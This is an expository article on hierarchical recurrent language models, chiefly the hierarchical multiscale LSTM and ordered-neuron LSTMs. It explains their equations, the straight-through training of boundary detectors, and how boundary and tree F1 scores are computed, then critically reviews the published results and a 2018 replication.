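# Hierarchical structure built into recurrent language models, and whether it matches linguistic structure

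## Nested structure in language and how a match is measured

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one character or word at a time, summarizes what it has read in a vector of numbers, and uses that vector to predict the next character or word. Nothing in the standard design refers to words, phrases or clauses. From 2016 on, several research groups changed the design to force the memory into nested units, with long-lived units containing short-lived ones. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) introduced a network that cuts text into segments within segments. *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a network with ranked memory cells, in which erasing a high-ranking cell also erases every cell below it.

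Both groups trained on text that was not annotated for linguistic structure and reported that the resulting units resembled ones linguists recognise. The resemblance could come from the architecture, the training text, surface cues such as spaces, or the procedure used to extract the structure from the network. Most of the work on these models dates from 2016 to 2020, though learned segmentation returned in 2025 and 2026 in language models that take raw bytes as input.

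### Segments and constituents

In text, letters make up morphemes, morphemes make up words, and words make up phrases. A morpheme is the smallest unit with a meaning or a grammatical function. In the sentence "Factory payrolls fell in September", the word *payrolls* contains three: *pay*, *roll* and the plural *-s*. A segment is a stretch of text between two boundaries that a model places. A model whose segments matched the words would place a boundary after every word. A higher level of the model might place no boundary after *factory* but one after *payrolls*, where a phrase ends.

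A constituent is a group of words that syntax treats as one unit. Klein and Manning (2005), in *Natural language grammar induction with a generative constituent-context model*, use this same sentence to illustrate the tests behind the idea. A speaker can replace *factory payrolls* with *three stocks* and still have a well-formed sentence, and *factory payrolls* turns up as a unit elsewhere, as in "They cut factory payrolls by 10%". Linguists do not treat *fell in* as a constituent. The whole analysis, in brackets, is:

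[ [Factory payrolls] [fell [in September]] ]

The brackets mark a noun phrase (*factory payrolls*), a verb phrase (*fell in September*) and, inside the verb phrase, a prepositional phrase (*in September*). The noun phrase closes after *payrolls*, and the prepositional phrase, the verb phrase and the sentence all close after *September*. A constituent cannot end while a smaller one inside it is still open, and Shen and colleagues wanted to build this property into a network's memory.

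A model that segments text has a fixed number of levels, usually one per layer, but the depth of a syntax tree varies from sentence to sentence. Shen and colleagues raise this mismatch as a limitation of the 2016 model.

### The recurrent network and the gates of the LSTM

The simplest recurrent network has one equation:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current item, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous item, and training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$. Each step overwrites the whole state, so the network retains information only if every step carries it forward. In 1995 El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, traced the difficulty of training such networks to the way the state at step $\tau$ affects the state at a later step $t$. This effect is a product of $t-\tau$ matrices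 of derivatives. The network can store information reliably only where those factors are smaller than 1, and the product then shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. If each step passed on nine tenths of the signal, about 3 per cent would remain after 34 characters, the length of the example sentence with its spaces.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) eases this with a separate vector of memory cells, $c_t$, and three gates that control it:

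$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\hat{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \hat{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each cell's old content is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\hat{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell is passed to the rest of the network. A cell whose forget gate stays at 1 keeps all its old content. In practice the gate falls below 1 and some content is lost at each step. At a constant 0.99, about 5 per cent remains after 300 steps. Chung and colleagues attribute a practical limit of a few hundred steps to this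 dilution.

Each cell has its own gate values. Liu, Xu and Song (2025), in *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the equations cell by cell, which makes the point easy to see. Leaving out an extra term in their version that lets a gate see its own cell's content, the forget gate of cell $j$ is

$$f_t^j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x_t + u_j \cdot h_{t-1} + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $u_j$ are that cell's own rows of weights. All cells receive the same input and the same previous state, but no term ties the gate of cell $j$ to the gate of cell $k$ at the same step. With three cells and gates close to 0 or 1, the network can erase any of eight subsets of its memory. Under a fixed ranking, as in the ordered gates of Shen and colleagues, only four remain: no cell, the lowest, the lowest two, or all three.

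"Independent" therefore means that the equations impose no order on the cells. Training may well produce cells that erase together, so the gates of a trained LSTM can still be related. Some cells of an ordinary LSTM can also hold information longer than others, but the design does not arrange those timescales in a hierarchy.

### Where a hierarchy can come from

In some networks, a person or another program supplies the boundaries. Chung and colleagues describe a two-layer network in which the lower layer reads characters and the upper layer updates only when a label marks the end of a word. At that point the lower layer passes its state up, then starts the next word from the upper layer's new state. Over the example sentence, the lower layer takes 34 steps and the upper layer takes five. Having fewer steps in the upper layer saves computation and shortens the product of derivatives. If each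 step preserves nine tenths of the signal, five steps preserve 59 per cent. Other researchers have supplied whole syntax trees from a trained parser. In all these systems, any match with linguistic structure comes from the supplied boundaries.

The hierarchical multiscale LSTM and the ordered-neurons LSTM receive no such labels. Their architectures impose only the form of the hierarchy, through boundary detectors in the first and ordered gates in the second, and training determines where the units begin and end. Such a network would produce nested units even on random letters, so only the placement of the boundaries can be evidence about language.

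An ordinary LSTM without this constraint might also contain a hierarchy, but researchers would have to look for it after training. Shen and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that LSTMs with enough capacity encode tree structure implicitly. If the same read-out finds equally good trees in an ordinary LSTM, the ordering of the cells did not produce the trees found in the special architectures.

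The idea of layers with different timescales is much older than either model. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, stacked recurrent networks so that each one predicts its next input and passes only the inputs it fails to predict to the network above. His earlier paper, *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, describes the higher network as working on a "slower, self-adjusting time scale", so Shen and colleagues seem to be mistaken in grouping his early work with models whose timescales are set in advance.

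El Hihi and Bengio fixed the rates by hand. They compared networks with one, two, three, four and six timescales on artificial sequences of 10 to 100 steps, where the network had to remember a pattern from the first three steps until the end. More timescales made the task easier to learn. In a further test, a four-timescale network generated the data, and hierarchical networks again did better, though data generated this way almost certainly suited them.

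The best-known fixed-rate design is the clockwork network. *A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014) divides the state into modules. Module $i$ has a period of $2^{i-1}$ steps and runs only when the step number is a multiple of that period. At step 6, for example, the modules with periods 1 and 2 run and the others keep their old values. Between modules, information flows only from slow to fast. In classifying 25 spoken words, the largest clockwork network had an error rate of 16.8 per cent, against 34.2 per cent for an LSTM with about the same number of parameters. Unlike speech frames, words in text do not arrive at even intervals, and Chung and colleagues object that an upper layer on a fixed schedule will not update in step with words of different lengths.

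### Scoring boundaries

The clockwork schedule can also illustrate how to score a segmentation. If the characters of "factory payrolls fell in september" are numbered from 1 to 34, counting spaces, the words end at positions 7, 16, 21, 24 and 34. Every segmentation has a boundary at the end of the text, so position 34 is not scored, which leaves four true boundaries. A module with a period of 8 runs at positions 8, 16, 24 and 32.

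Boundary precision is the share of the placed boundaries that are correct, and boundary recall is the share of the true boundaries that the model placed. The module correctly places boundaries at positions 16 and 24, so precision and recall are both 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. These matches are luck, because adding a quotation mark in front of the sentence moves every word one position along and leaves only one match.

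Neither number means much alone. A detector that fires after every character has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 12 per cent (4 out of 33). The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, which stays low if either is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{placed} + \text{true}}$$

For the detector that always fires, F1 is 22 per cent.

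Word-boundary scores depend on how the scorer treats spaces. A detector that fires on every space places boundaries at 8, 17, 22 and 25, each one character too late, and scores zero. If the scorer counts the space as the end of the word, the same detector scores 100. A report of word boundaries therefore needs to state its convention, and a high score on ordinary English text may reflect only sensitivity to the space character. Chung and colleagues motivate their model partly by languages that do not separate words cleanly with spaces, and such text is a much harder test.

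### Scoring trees

Comparing two syntax trees means comparing their spans, the stretches of consecutive words that each tree groups together. Klein and Manning (2002), in *A Generative Constituent-Context Model for Improved Grammar Induction*, count how many spans a model's tree shares with the linguists' tree. They ignore labels such as "noun phrase" and discard single words and the whole sentence, because every tree of the sentence contains those spans. Unlabelled F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the remaining spans.

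The tree for the example sentence has three such phrases: *factory payrolls*, *fell in September* and *in September*. Two trees built without using the words compare with it as follows.

| Tree | Spans that count | Shared with the linguists' tree | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching: each word joins everything to its right | payrolls fell in September; fell in September; in September | 2 of 3 | 66.7 |
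| Left-branching: each word joins everything to its left | factory payrolls; factory payrolls fell; factory payrolls fell in | 1 of 3 | 33.3 |

A five-word sentence has 14 possible binary trees, in which every group splits into exactly two parts. The average F1 over all 14 is 33.3, so left-branching does no better than chance on this sentence. A balanced tree that splits the sentence after the second word and then after the third matches the linguists' analysis exactly. One sentence is too little evidence to judge a method, and published scores are averages over thousands of sentences.

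The score depends on which spans are counted and how scores are averaged, and Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019), in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*, found that papers differ on both. If the whole sentence had counted as a span, right-branching would have scored 75 instead of 66.7, and if single words had counted too, it would have scored 88.9. Sentence-level F1 is the mean of the scores of the individual sentences, while corpus-level F1 pools all the spans first. Suppose a three-word sentence scores 100 on its single span, and in a twenty-word sentence 3 of the model's 18 spans are among the linguists' 12, for a score of 20. The sentence-level F1 is 60 and the corpus-level F1 is 25. Kim and colleagues use sentence-level F1 and drop the trivial spans (whole sentences and single words), following Shen and colleagues.

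### Trivial trees and the ceiling

The hand-made trees come from the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Studies often use two selections of these sentences. The WSJ test set has 2,416 sentences of all lengths, while WSJ10 has the 7,422 sentences with at most ten words after punctuation is removed. Some WSJ10 sentences are also in the language models' training data, so the models are not tested only on new text. This is less serious for models that never see the trees.

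Shen and colleagues used both selections to score four kinds of tree that need no training. Kim and colleagues repeated three of them on the WSJ test set, got slightly different scores, and added results for Chinese.

| Tree | WSJ10, Shen and colleagues | WSJ test, Shen and colleagues | WSJ test, Kim and colleagues | Chinese test set, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.7 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 15.7 |
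| Balanced | 43.4 | 24.5 | – | – |
| Left-branching | 19.6 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| Right-branching | 56.6 | 39.8 | 39.5 | 20.0 |
| Best possible binary tree | – | – | 84.3 | 81.1 |

All four trivial scores are lower on longer sentences, which leave far more room for error because they have more possible trees. A ten-word sentence already has 4,862 possible binary trees. Scores on WSJ10 are therefore not comparable with scores on the WSJ test set.

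Right-branching trees score more than twice as high as random trees on the WSJ test set because English tends to put the short element first and the long one after it, as in *fell* followed by *in September*. A model with a branching bias, whose trees branch to the right whatever the sentence, can therefore score nearly 40 without having learned anything about the sentence. The bias may also come from the procedure that turns a network's numbers into a tree, such as the greedy parser used with several of these models. In Chinese, right-branching trees score only 20.0, about four points above chance, so testing a second language is a useful check.

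Klein and Manning caution against reading too much into a failure to beat the right-branching baseline. They argue that right-branching encodes a significant fact about English, so a system that starts without that fact can learn something real and still score lower. Their warning is fair, but showing that a model has learned something despite a lower score requires other evidence, for instance that it finds noun phrases which a right-branching tree misses.

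At the other end of the scale, 100 is out of reach. The models return binary trees, and the linguists' trees are often flatter. The treebank puts no bracket around *third quarter* inside *the third quarter*, but a binary tree has to group two of the three words. For a sentence of $n$ words, a binary tree always has $n-2$ spans that count. If the linguists' tree has $g$, the best a binary tree can do is to include them all, which gives

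$$F_1^{\max} = \frac{2g}{(n-2)+g}$$

If the annotators had left out the verb phrase in the example sentence, $g$ would be 2, and the perfect binary tree would score 80, with full recall and a precision of two thirds. Kim and colleagues put the average ceiling for the English test set at 84.3. The right-branching tree scores about 45 points below that ceiling, so a gain of five points closes about a ninth of the gap.

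A model can lose precision for extra spans that are not errors. Klein and Manning call the treebank "a sometimes arbitrary or even inconsistent gold standard". Their system regularly grouped an adjective with its noun inside a longer noun phrase, which the treebank does not mark but they consider correct in most cases. The system also attached the possessive *'s* to the noun after it, while the treebank attaches it to the noun before. Linguists have argued for both analyses.

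## The hierarchical multiscale LSTM of 2016

Chung and colleagues stacked LSTM layers and added a one-unit boundary detector to every layer except the top one. The detector outputs 1 when the layer's current segment ends and 0 at every other step. The network used in the text experiments has three layers, and so two detectors. The bottom layer takes characters as input, and each higher layer receives the state of the layer below only when the lower layer reaches a boundary.

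### UPDATE, COPY and FLUSH

Let $z_t^\ell$ be the output of the detector in layer $\ell$ at step $t$. At each step a layer carries out one of three operations. Two boundary values determine which one: the layer's own value at the previous step, $p = z_{t-1}^\ell$, and the current value in the layer below, $q = z_t^{\ell-1}$. The memory cells become

$$c_t^\ell = \begin{cases} c_{t-1}^\ell & p = 0,\ q = 0 \quad \text{(COPY)} \\ f_t^\ell \circ c_{t-1}^\ell + i_t^\ell \circ \hat{c}_t^\ell & p = 0,\ q = 1 \quad \text{(UPDATE)} \\ i_t^\ell \circ \hat{c}_t^\ell & p = 1 \quad \text{(FLUSH)} \end{cases}$$

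UPDATE is the ordinary LSTM step. COPY leaves the cells and the output state $h$ unchanged, so a layer can keep its state over any number of characters without the gradual fading that occurs in an ordinary LSTM. FLUSH discards the old cell values and starts again from the candidate $\hat{c}_t^\ell$. After an UPDATE or a FLUSH, the layer computes $h_t^\ell = o_t^\ell \circ \tanh(c_t^\ell)$ as usual.

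The bottom layer receives a character at every step, so $z_t^0$ is always 1 and the layer never copies. The top layer has no detector and never flushes.

Suppose a two-layer network reads *the cat* followed by a space, and the bottom detector fires on spaces.

| Step | Character | Bottom layer | Bottom detector | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | UPDATE | 0 | COPY |
| 2 | h | UPDATE | 0 | COPY |
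| 3 | e | UPDATE | 0 | COPY |
| 4 | space | UPDATE | 1 | UPDATE |
| 5 | c | FLUSH | 0 | COPY |
| 6 | a | UPDATE | 0 | COPY |
| 7 | t | UPDATE | 0 | COPY |
| 8 | space | UPDATE | 1 | UPDATE |

At step 4 the bottom layer closes its first segment, and the top layer takes its first real step, reading a state that summarises *the* and the space. At step 5 the bottom layer flushes and starts on *cat*. Chung and colleagues describe FLUSH as two actions, passing the summary up and resetting the layer. In the equations, the layer passes the summary up at the boundary step and resets one step later.

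With a third layer on top, the middle layer would have its own detector. If that detector fired at step 8, the third layer would update at that step and the middle layer would flush at step 9.

### Connections between the layers

The gates, the candidate and the detector all draw on one vector, which adds up three inputs and a constant:

$$s_t^\ell = U^\ell h_{t-1}^\ell + z_t^{\ell-1} W^\ell h_t^{\ell-1} + z_{t-1}^\ell V^\ell h_{t-1}^{\ell+1} + b^\ell$$

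The first term is the layer's own previous state. The second is the state of the layer below, or the character itself in the bottom layer, and is included only if the layer below has just reached a boundary. The third, the top-down connection, brings in the state of the layer above, but only on the step after the layer's own boundary. For a layer with 512 cells, $s_t^\ell$ has 2,049 entries. The three gates and the candidate use 512 each, and the detector uses the last one.

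At step 5 of the example, the top-down connection gives the bottom layer a state that includes information from *the*. The bottom layer therefore starts processing *cat* with some context, even though it has just reset its cell state.

Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018) point out in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* that information from the old segment leaks into the new one after a FLUSH, because the gates and the candidate still depend on $h_{t-1}^\ell$. Chung and colleagues' description of FLUSH as a hard reset that completely erases the layer's previous state is therefore too strong.

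The equations do not quite guarantee nested segments either. On the step after its own boundary, the middle layer flushes and recomputes its detector even if the bottom layer has not closed a segment. If the new value is 1 in that case, the middle layer places a boundary inside a bottom-layer segment. On all other steps, the middle layer can close a segment only where the bottom layer does, provided that a copying layer keeps its detector at 0.

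### Training a detector that outputs 0 or 1

The model is trained only to predict the next character, so the boundary detectors learn from the prediction error alone. At every step, an output module weights the state of each of the three layers with a learned gate, combines them, and assigns a probability to every possible next character.

Let $x$ be the entry of $s_t^\ell$ that belongs to the detector. The network first passes $x$ through a hard sigmoid, a ramp that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides:

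$$\tilde{z} = \max\left(0, \min\left(1, \frac{ax+1}{2}\right)\right)$$

The number $a$ sets the slope of the ramp. The detector outputs 1 if $\tilde{z}$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

This last step makes the detector hard to train. Gradient training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would change the error. A small change in $x$ almost never moves $\tilde{z}$ across the threshold, so the output stays the same and the derivative is zero. With the true derivative, the detector's weights would receive no training signal.

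Chung and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard 0/1 decision in the forward pass and substitutes the derivative of a smoother function in the backward pass. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The original version sets the derivative of the threshold to 1. Chung and colleagues use the derivative of the hard sigmoid, which is $a/2$ when $x$ lies between $-1/a$ and $1/a$ and zero elsewhere.

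For example, if $x = 0.4$ and $a = 1$, then $\tilde{z}$ is 0.7 and the detector outputs 1. The backward pass treats the output as 0.7 on a ramp of slope 0.5. If a boundary at this point made the prediction worse, training lowers $x$ a little, and after enough corrections the detector stops firing there.

The estimator is biased, because the substitute derivative belongs to a function that the network does not compute in the forward pass. Slope annealing reduces the mismatch by making the ramp steeper as training goes on. On Penn Treebank the schedule was

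$$a = \min(5,\ 1 + 0.04 \times \text{epochs})$$

where an epoch is one pass through the training text, so $a$ rises from 1 to 5 over 100 epochs. Kádár and colleagues give the range as 0.5 to 2.5, which is the same schedule, because they define the slope as $a/2$.

The slope directly affects the training signal but not where boundaries fall, since $\tilde{z}$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $x$ is positive, whatever the value of $a$. At $a = 1$, the detector learns from any step with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. At $a = 5$, the range shrinks to between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, so the case with $x = 0.4$ no longer produces any correction. This is probably why Chung and colleagues found that a steep slope at the start can make training difficult, since most detector outputs would produce no correction before the network had learned where boundaries help.

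Research on the estimator gives some reason for caution about the boundaries learned with it. Bengio, Léonard and Courville note that its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of units but not necessarily when it passes through several. In the hierarchical network, the gradient may pass through several detectors and many time steps. *MuProp* (2015) describes the estimator as biased but low in variance and effective in practice, and reports that an unbiased alternative did significantly better on certain tasks. Chung and colleagues chose the biased method because the unbiased ones they considered, such as REINFORCE, give much noisier gradients.

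Some researchers use the name "straight-through estimator" for any constant substitute derivative, while others use it for a separately derived estimator for units that output 0 or 1 at random, according to *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). The choice of estimator can matter a good deal. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stayed below roughly 93 per cent when the hidden layer used the simplest straight-through version, but rose above 98 per cent when the hidden layer used another estimator and only the output layer kept the straight-through one. Those networks are very different from a language model, but boundary detectors are hidden units too, so where they place boundaries may also depend partly on the estimator.

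### Why the detectors do not fire at every step

The trained networks did not fire their boundary detectors all the time, although nothing in the objective limits the number of boundaries. Chung and colleagues remark that constant firing might be expected, since each boundary sends new information to the layer above.

Chung et al. conjecture that FLUSH gives a boundary a drawback as well as a benefit. The layer above receives a new summary, but the layer that detected the boundary loses the content of its cells. Training would settle on a balance between the two.

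The extreme cases make the conjecture plausible. If both detectors stayed at 0, the two upper layers would never update, and the network would amount to a one-layer LSTM. If both stayed at 1, the two lower layers would discard their cell states at every character, and only the top layer would have an LSTM's memory. A network whose detectors fire only some of the time can use all three layers.

The conjecture could also explain why boundaries might fall near the ends of words. Within a word, the letters so far are the best guide to the next letter. They matter much less after the space, so discarding them there does little harm to prediction. If so, a detector marks places where the recent characters have stopped being useful for prediction, and these are often, but not necessarily, linguistic boundaries. Chung and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of their results and did not run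 an experiment to isolate how much the reset harms prediction.

### Prediction scores

Chung and colleagues tested the network on Penn Treebank and two Wikipedia datasets. Text8 has 100 million characters and uses only 26 letters and the space. Hutter Wikipedia keeps punctuation and page markup and has 205 different symbols. Scores are in bits per character (bpc), the average number of bits needed to encode the next character using the model's predictions, and lower is better.

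| Text | Hierarchical multiscale LSTM | Their ordinary LSTM | Best other neural network in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Text8 | 1.29 | 1.39 (uncertain) | 1.36 |
| Hutter Wikipedia | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.32 |

Kádár and colleagues give 1.39 as the ordinary LSTM's score on Text8 and attribute it to Chung and colleagues. But Chung and colleagues' Text8 table doesn't include an LSTM of their own, and 1.39 is also their LSTM's score on Hutter Wikipedia, so the figure may be a mistake or may come from another version of the paper. The comparison with 1.36, the score of an LSTM that another group trained with batch normalisation, is safer.

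The network set a new best score on Text8 and tied with the best neural network on Hutter Wikipedia, although decomp8, a specialised compression program, did better there with 1.28. The paper's introduction also claims the best result on Penn Treebank, but its table lists another model with a better score, 1.23. The conclusion more accurately calls the Penn Treebank result comparable to the state of the art.

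The Penn Treebank experiments tested several versions of the detector, which helps show where the gain came from. All of them, and the ordinary LSTM that scored 1.29, used layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to make training more stable. A version with soft boundaries, where the detector can output any value between 0 and 1, scored 1.27, as did a version that output 1 with probability $\tilde{z}$ and 0 otherwise. The hard threshold scored 1.25, and adding slope annealing lowered this to 1.24. Chung and colleagues did not use annealing on the other two texts because they had difficulty finding a good schedule for large datasets.

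The soft version does not cut the text into definite segments, yet it accounts for 0.02 of the 0.05 bits gained over the ordinary LSTM. The rest of the gain comes in steps of 0.02 and 0.01 bits. The table gives one score per version and does not show how much scores vary between training runs. Layer normalisation alone improved scores by 0.03 bits on Text8 and 0.02 on Hutter Wikipedia. Hard boundaries may well help prediction, but differences this small are weak evidence that they do.

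Boundaries that depend on the text have a clearer advantage over fixed timescales. A clockwork network with layer normalisation, whose modules run on a preset schedule, scored 1.40 bits per character (bpc) on Penn Treebank, much worse than both the ordinary LSTM and the hierarchical one. But a lower bpc does not establish that the boundaries match words or phrases.

### The boundary pictures

The evidence for a match consists of figures showing selected passages. Chung and colleagues ran trained networks over 270 characters of validation text from Penn Treebank and from Hutter Wikipedia, and marked every step where a detector fired.

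In both passages the first-layer detector tended to fire at a space or just after one. It also fired inside words. In the newspaper passage it split *telephone* into its two morphemes, *tele* and *phone*. Chung and colleagues suggest that the detector fires partly because the next letter is hard to predict, as it is after *tele*, which can have many different endings. That would explain the split even if the model had learned nothing about morphemes.

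The second layer is harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia passage it tended to fire at the end of a word or after a group of two or three symbols, so its boundaries did not clearly mark phrases. In the newspaper passage its segments were longer and included "consumers may", "want to move their telephones a" and "little closer to the tv set". Chung and colleagues consider these reasonable semantic or syntactic boundaries.

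They are only partly right. A verb phrase does begin at *want*, but the usual analysis groups *may* with that verb phrase, so *consumers may* is not a constituent. The next boundary falls inside the phrase *a little closer*, between *a* and *little*. A unit that marks the ends of constituents should have fired after *consumers* and after *telephones*.

For the newspaper passage Chung and colleagues also counted how often each layer took a step, whether by UPDATE or by FLUSH.

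| Layer | Steps over 270 characters | Average characters per step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 270 | 1 |
| Second | 56 | 4.8 |
| Third | 9 | 30 |

An ordinary three-layer LSTM would take 810 steps, and this network took 335, about 59 per cent fewer. This does not necessarily make training faster, because in the equations Kádár and colleagues give for processing many texts at once, the network computes the gates at every step and then discards the results it does not need.

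The counts also give the number of boundaries. The third layer updates only when the second-layer detector fires, so that detector fired nine times. The second layer updates at each first-layer boundary and after each of its own, so there were between 47 and 56 first-layer boundaries. The average first-layer segment was about five or six characters long, close to the length of an English word with its space. The layers therefore settled on different timescales, as Chung and colleagues intended, but the counts don't show whether the boundaries were in the right places. Updating the second layer every five characters and the third every 30, regardless of the text, would have produced almost the same counts, 54 and 9.

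The third layer's update rate is another reason to doubt that it captures phrases. Chung and colleagues trained on stretches of 100 characters, carrying the state but not the gradient from one stretch to the next. At one step per 30 characters, the third layer takes only about three steps per stretch. Training could therefore teach it little about relations spanning more than a few of its segments.

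Chung and colleagues do not report precision or recall for the boundaries against either words or phrases. They picture the boundaries in two passages of 270 characters, which is too little text to measure how often the first detector misses a space or splits a word in the wrong place, or whether the second detector finds phrase edges more often than chance. Kádár and colleagues later failed to reproduce the pictured boundaries.

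### Spaces as a cue

The spaces were also in the input, and a detector can find them without learning anything about words. The bottom detector's input $x$ depends directly on the current character, so a detector that gives a large positive weight to the space and negative weights to the letters will fire at every space, without any memory of earlier characters. Chung and colleagues are right that no label identified the space as a boundary, and it is somewhat interesting that the network learned to use it as one.

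Chung and colleagues' second experiment, on handwriting, has the same limitation. The network predicted the next position of a pen from the previous ones. It scored an average log-likelihood of 1,137 per sequence, or 1,167 with slope annealing, against 1,081 for an ordinary LSTM (higher is better). They show the second layer's segments alongside the pen strokes, but each input point includes a marker for whether the pen has left the paper, so the input marks the ends of strokes just as spaces mark the ends of words in the language model's input.

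In *Learning to Discover, Ground and Use Words with Segmental Neural Language Models*, Kawakami, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) trained a two-level hierarchical multiscale LSTM on text without spaces. The text was a version of the Brent corpus, a collection of speech to children aged 13 to 23 months, in which each character stands for one English speech sound. A word counted only if the model placed both its edges correctly. Despite careful tuning, the network failed to find good segments.

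At least some of the words could be recovered from that text. A Bayesian model that builds up a vocabulary as it segments reached an F1 of 56.9, with settings chosen for prediction rather than segmentation. An ordinary LSTM also did well when Kawakami and colleagues placed boundaries at peaks in its surprisal, a criterion Jeffrey Elman proposed in 1990, but it did much worse on other texts. If surprisal drives the detectors, as Chung and colleagues suggest, an ordinary network can supply the same signal.

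The failure on the Brent corpus is not conclusive, because the corpus is far smaller than Text8 and a network trained on more text might have learned more. But the experiment is the most direct test of whether the first layer finds words or spaces, and the result suggests that it finds spaces.

Luo and Zhu (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Mixed Hierarchical Structures for Natural Language Processing*, use words as input units and take sentence boundaries from punctuation, so their model has to learn only the phrase boundaries. They train it to classify documents instead of to predict the next character, and the phrases it learns average 4.72 words.

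## The 2018 replication of the hierarchical multiscale LSTM

In 2018 Kádár and colleagues retrained the hierarchical multiscale LSTM to test whether its prediction scores depend on finding good linguistic units. They considered the model promising for linguistic research because researchers can read its boundaries directly instead of inferring structure from the hidden states. Their scores came close to the published ones on Penn Treebank but not on Text8, and their networks did not reproduce the published segments.

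### The code and the paper

Chung and colleagues shared their code on request. It covered the Penn Treebank experiments, and it differed from the published description in several places.

| Detail | Published description | Shared code | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Used in the best models | Absent | Added to every layer |
| Learning rate | Divided by 50 when validation scores stop improving | No schedule; 500 epochs | Divided by 50, with a check after each epoch and early stopping |
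| COPY in the top layer | Keeps the cells and the output state | Keeps only the cells | Both versions tested |
| Weight penalty and starting weights | No details | Specific settings | Settings from the code |
| Test procedure | Few details | Absent | State carried through the whole test set |

In the code's version of COPY, the top layer kept its cells but recomputed its output gate at every step, so its output kept changing. A full COPY would have held the output fixed. No new text reaches the layer at those steps, so the changes depend only on the layer's own earlier output. The changing output could give the rest of the network a rough measure of the time since the last boundary. This may be why the code's version predicted slightly better, although Kádár and colleagues did not test this explanation.

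### Prediction scores

The replication kept the slope of the boundary detector fixed, so the comparable published score on Penn Treebank is the 1.25 bits per character obtained without slope annealing, rather than the 1.24 obtained with it.

| Network | Penn Treebank | Text8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, as published | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Hierarchical, replication with the paper's COPY | 1.29 | 1.36 |
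| Hierarchical, replication with the code's COPY | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| Ordinary three-layer LSTM, as published | 1.29 | uncertain |
| Ordinary three-layer LSTM, replication | 1.32 | 1.37 |

Kádár and colleagues regard the version with the original paper's COPY operation as their most faithful one. Its Penn Treebank score was 0.04 bits worse than the published score, but their ordinary LSTM was also 0.03 bits worse than the published baseline. The hierarchical network therefore kept roughly its original advantage on this corpus, beating the ordinary LSTM by 0.03 bits with this version of COPY and 0.05 with the other, compared with 0.04 in the original paper.

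On Text8 the advantage shrank to 0.01 bits. The replication scored 1.36, the same as the batch-normalised LSTM, which the original network had beaten by 0.07. Layer normalisation probably does not explain the whole shortfall, since Chung and colleagues reached 1.32 on Text8 without it. But normalising the wrong layers could have made the score worse, which Kádár and colleagues mention as a possible cause. They did no further experiments on Text8 and ran all their ablations, changing or removing one part of the model at a time, on Penn Treebank.

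### The ablations

The base version in the table below uses the learning-rate schedule, layer normalisation, the code's COPY and a slope of 0.5. The boundary columns give the share of characters at which each detector fired.

| Version | bpc | First-layer boundaries | Second-layer boundaries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.27 | 42% | 9% | 4.67 |
| The paper's COPY | 1.29 | 41% | 25% | 1.64 |
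| No layer normalisation | 1.32 | 25% | 16% | 1.56 |
| No layer normalisation or schedule | 1.39 | 23% | 15% | 1.53 |
| Slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 31% | 21% | 1.48 |
| Slope 0.125 | 1.28 | 41% | 23% | 1.78 |
| No top-down connections | 1.28 | 64% | 28% | 2.29 |
| Simpler output layer | 1.25 | 64% | 31% | 2.06 |

The training schedule improved the score by 0.07 bits and layer normalisation by another 0.05. Their combined gain was more than twice the largest gap between the hierarchical network and the ordinary LSTM.

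Removing the top-down connections worsened performance by only 0.01 bits, perhaps because some context leaks through a FLUSH even without them. Without the connections, the first-layer boundary detector also fired more often, at 64 per cent of characters instead of 42. That is surprising, because a boundary no longer brought the bottom layer any information from above.

The most revealing ablation changed the output layer. Kádár and colleagues removed the learned gates that weight the three layers and instead applied a single linear map to the three layers' concatenated states. The hierarchical network improved from 1.27 to 1.25, their best result, which matched the published score. The ordinary LSTM improved much more, from 1.32 to 1.26.

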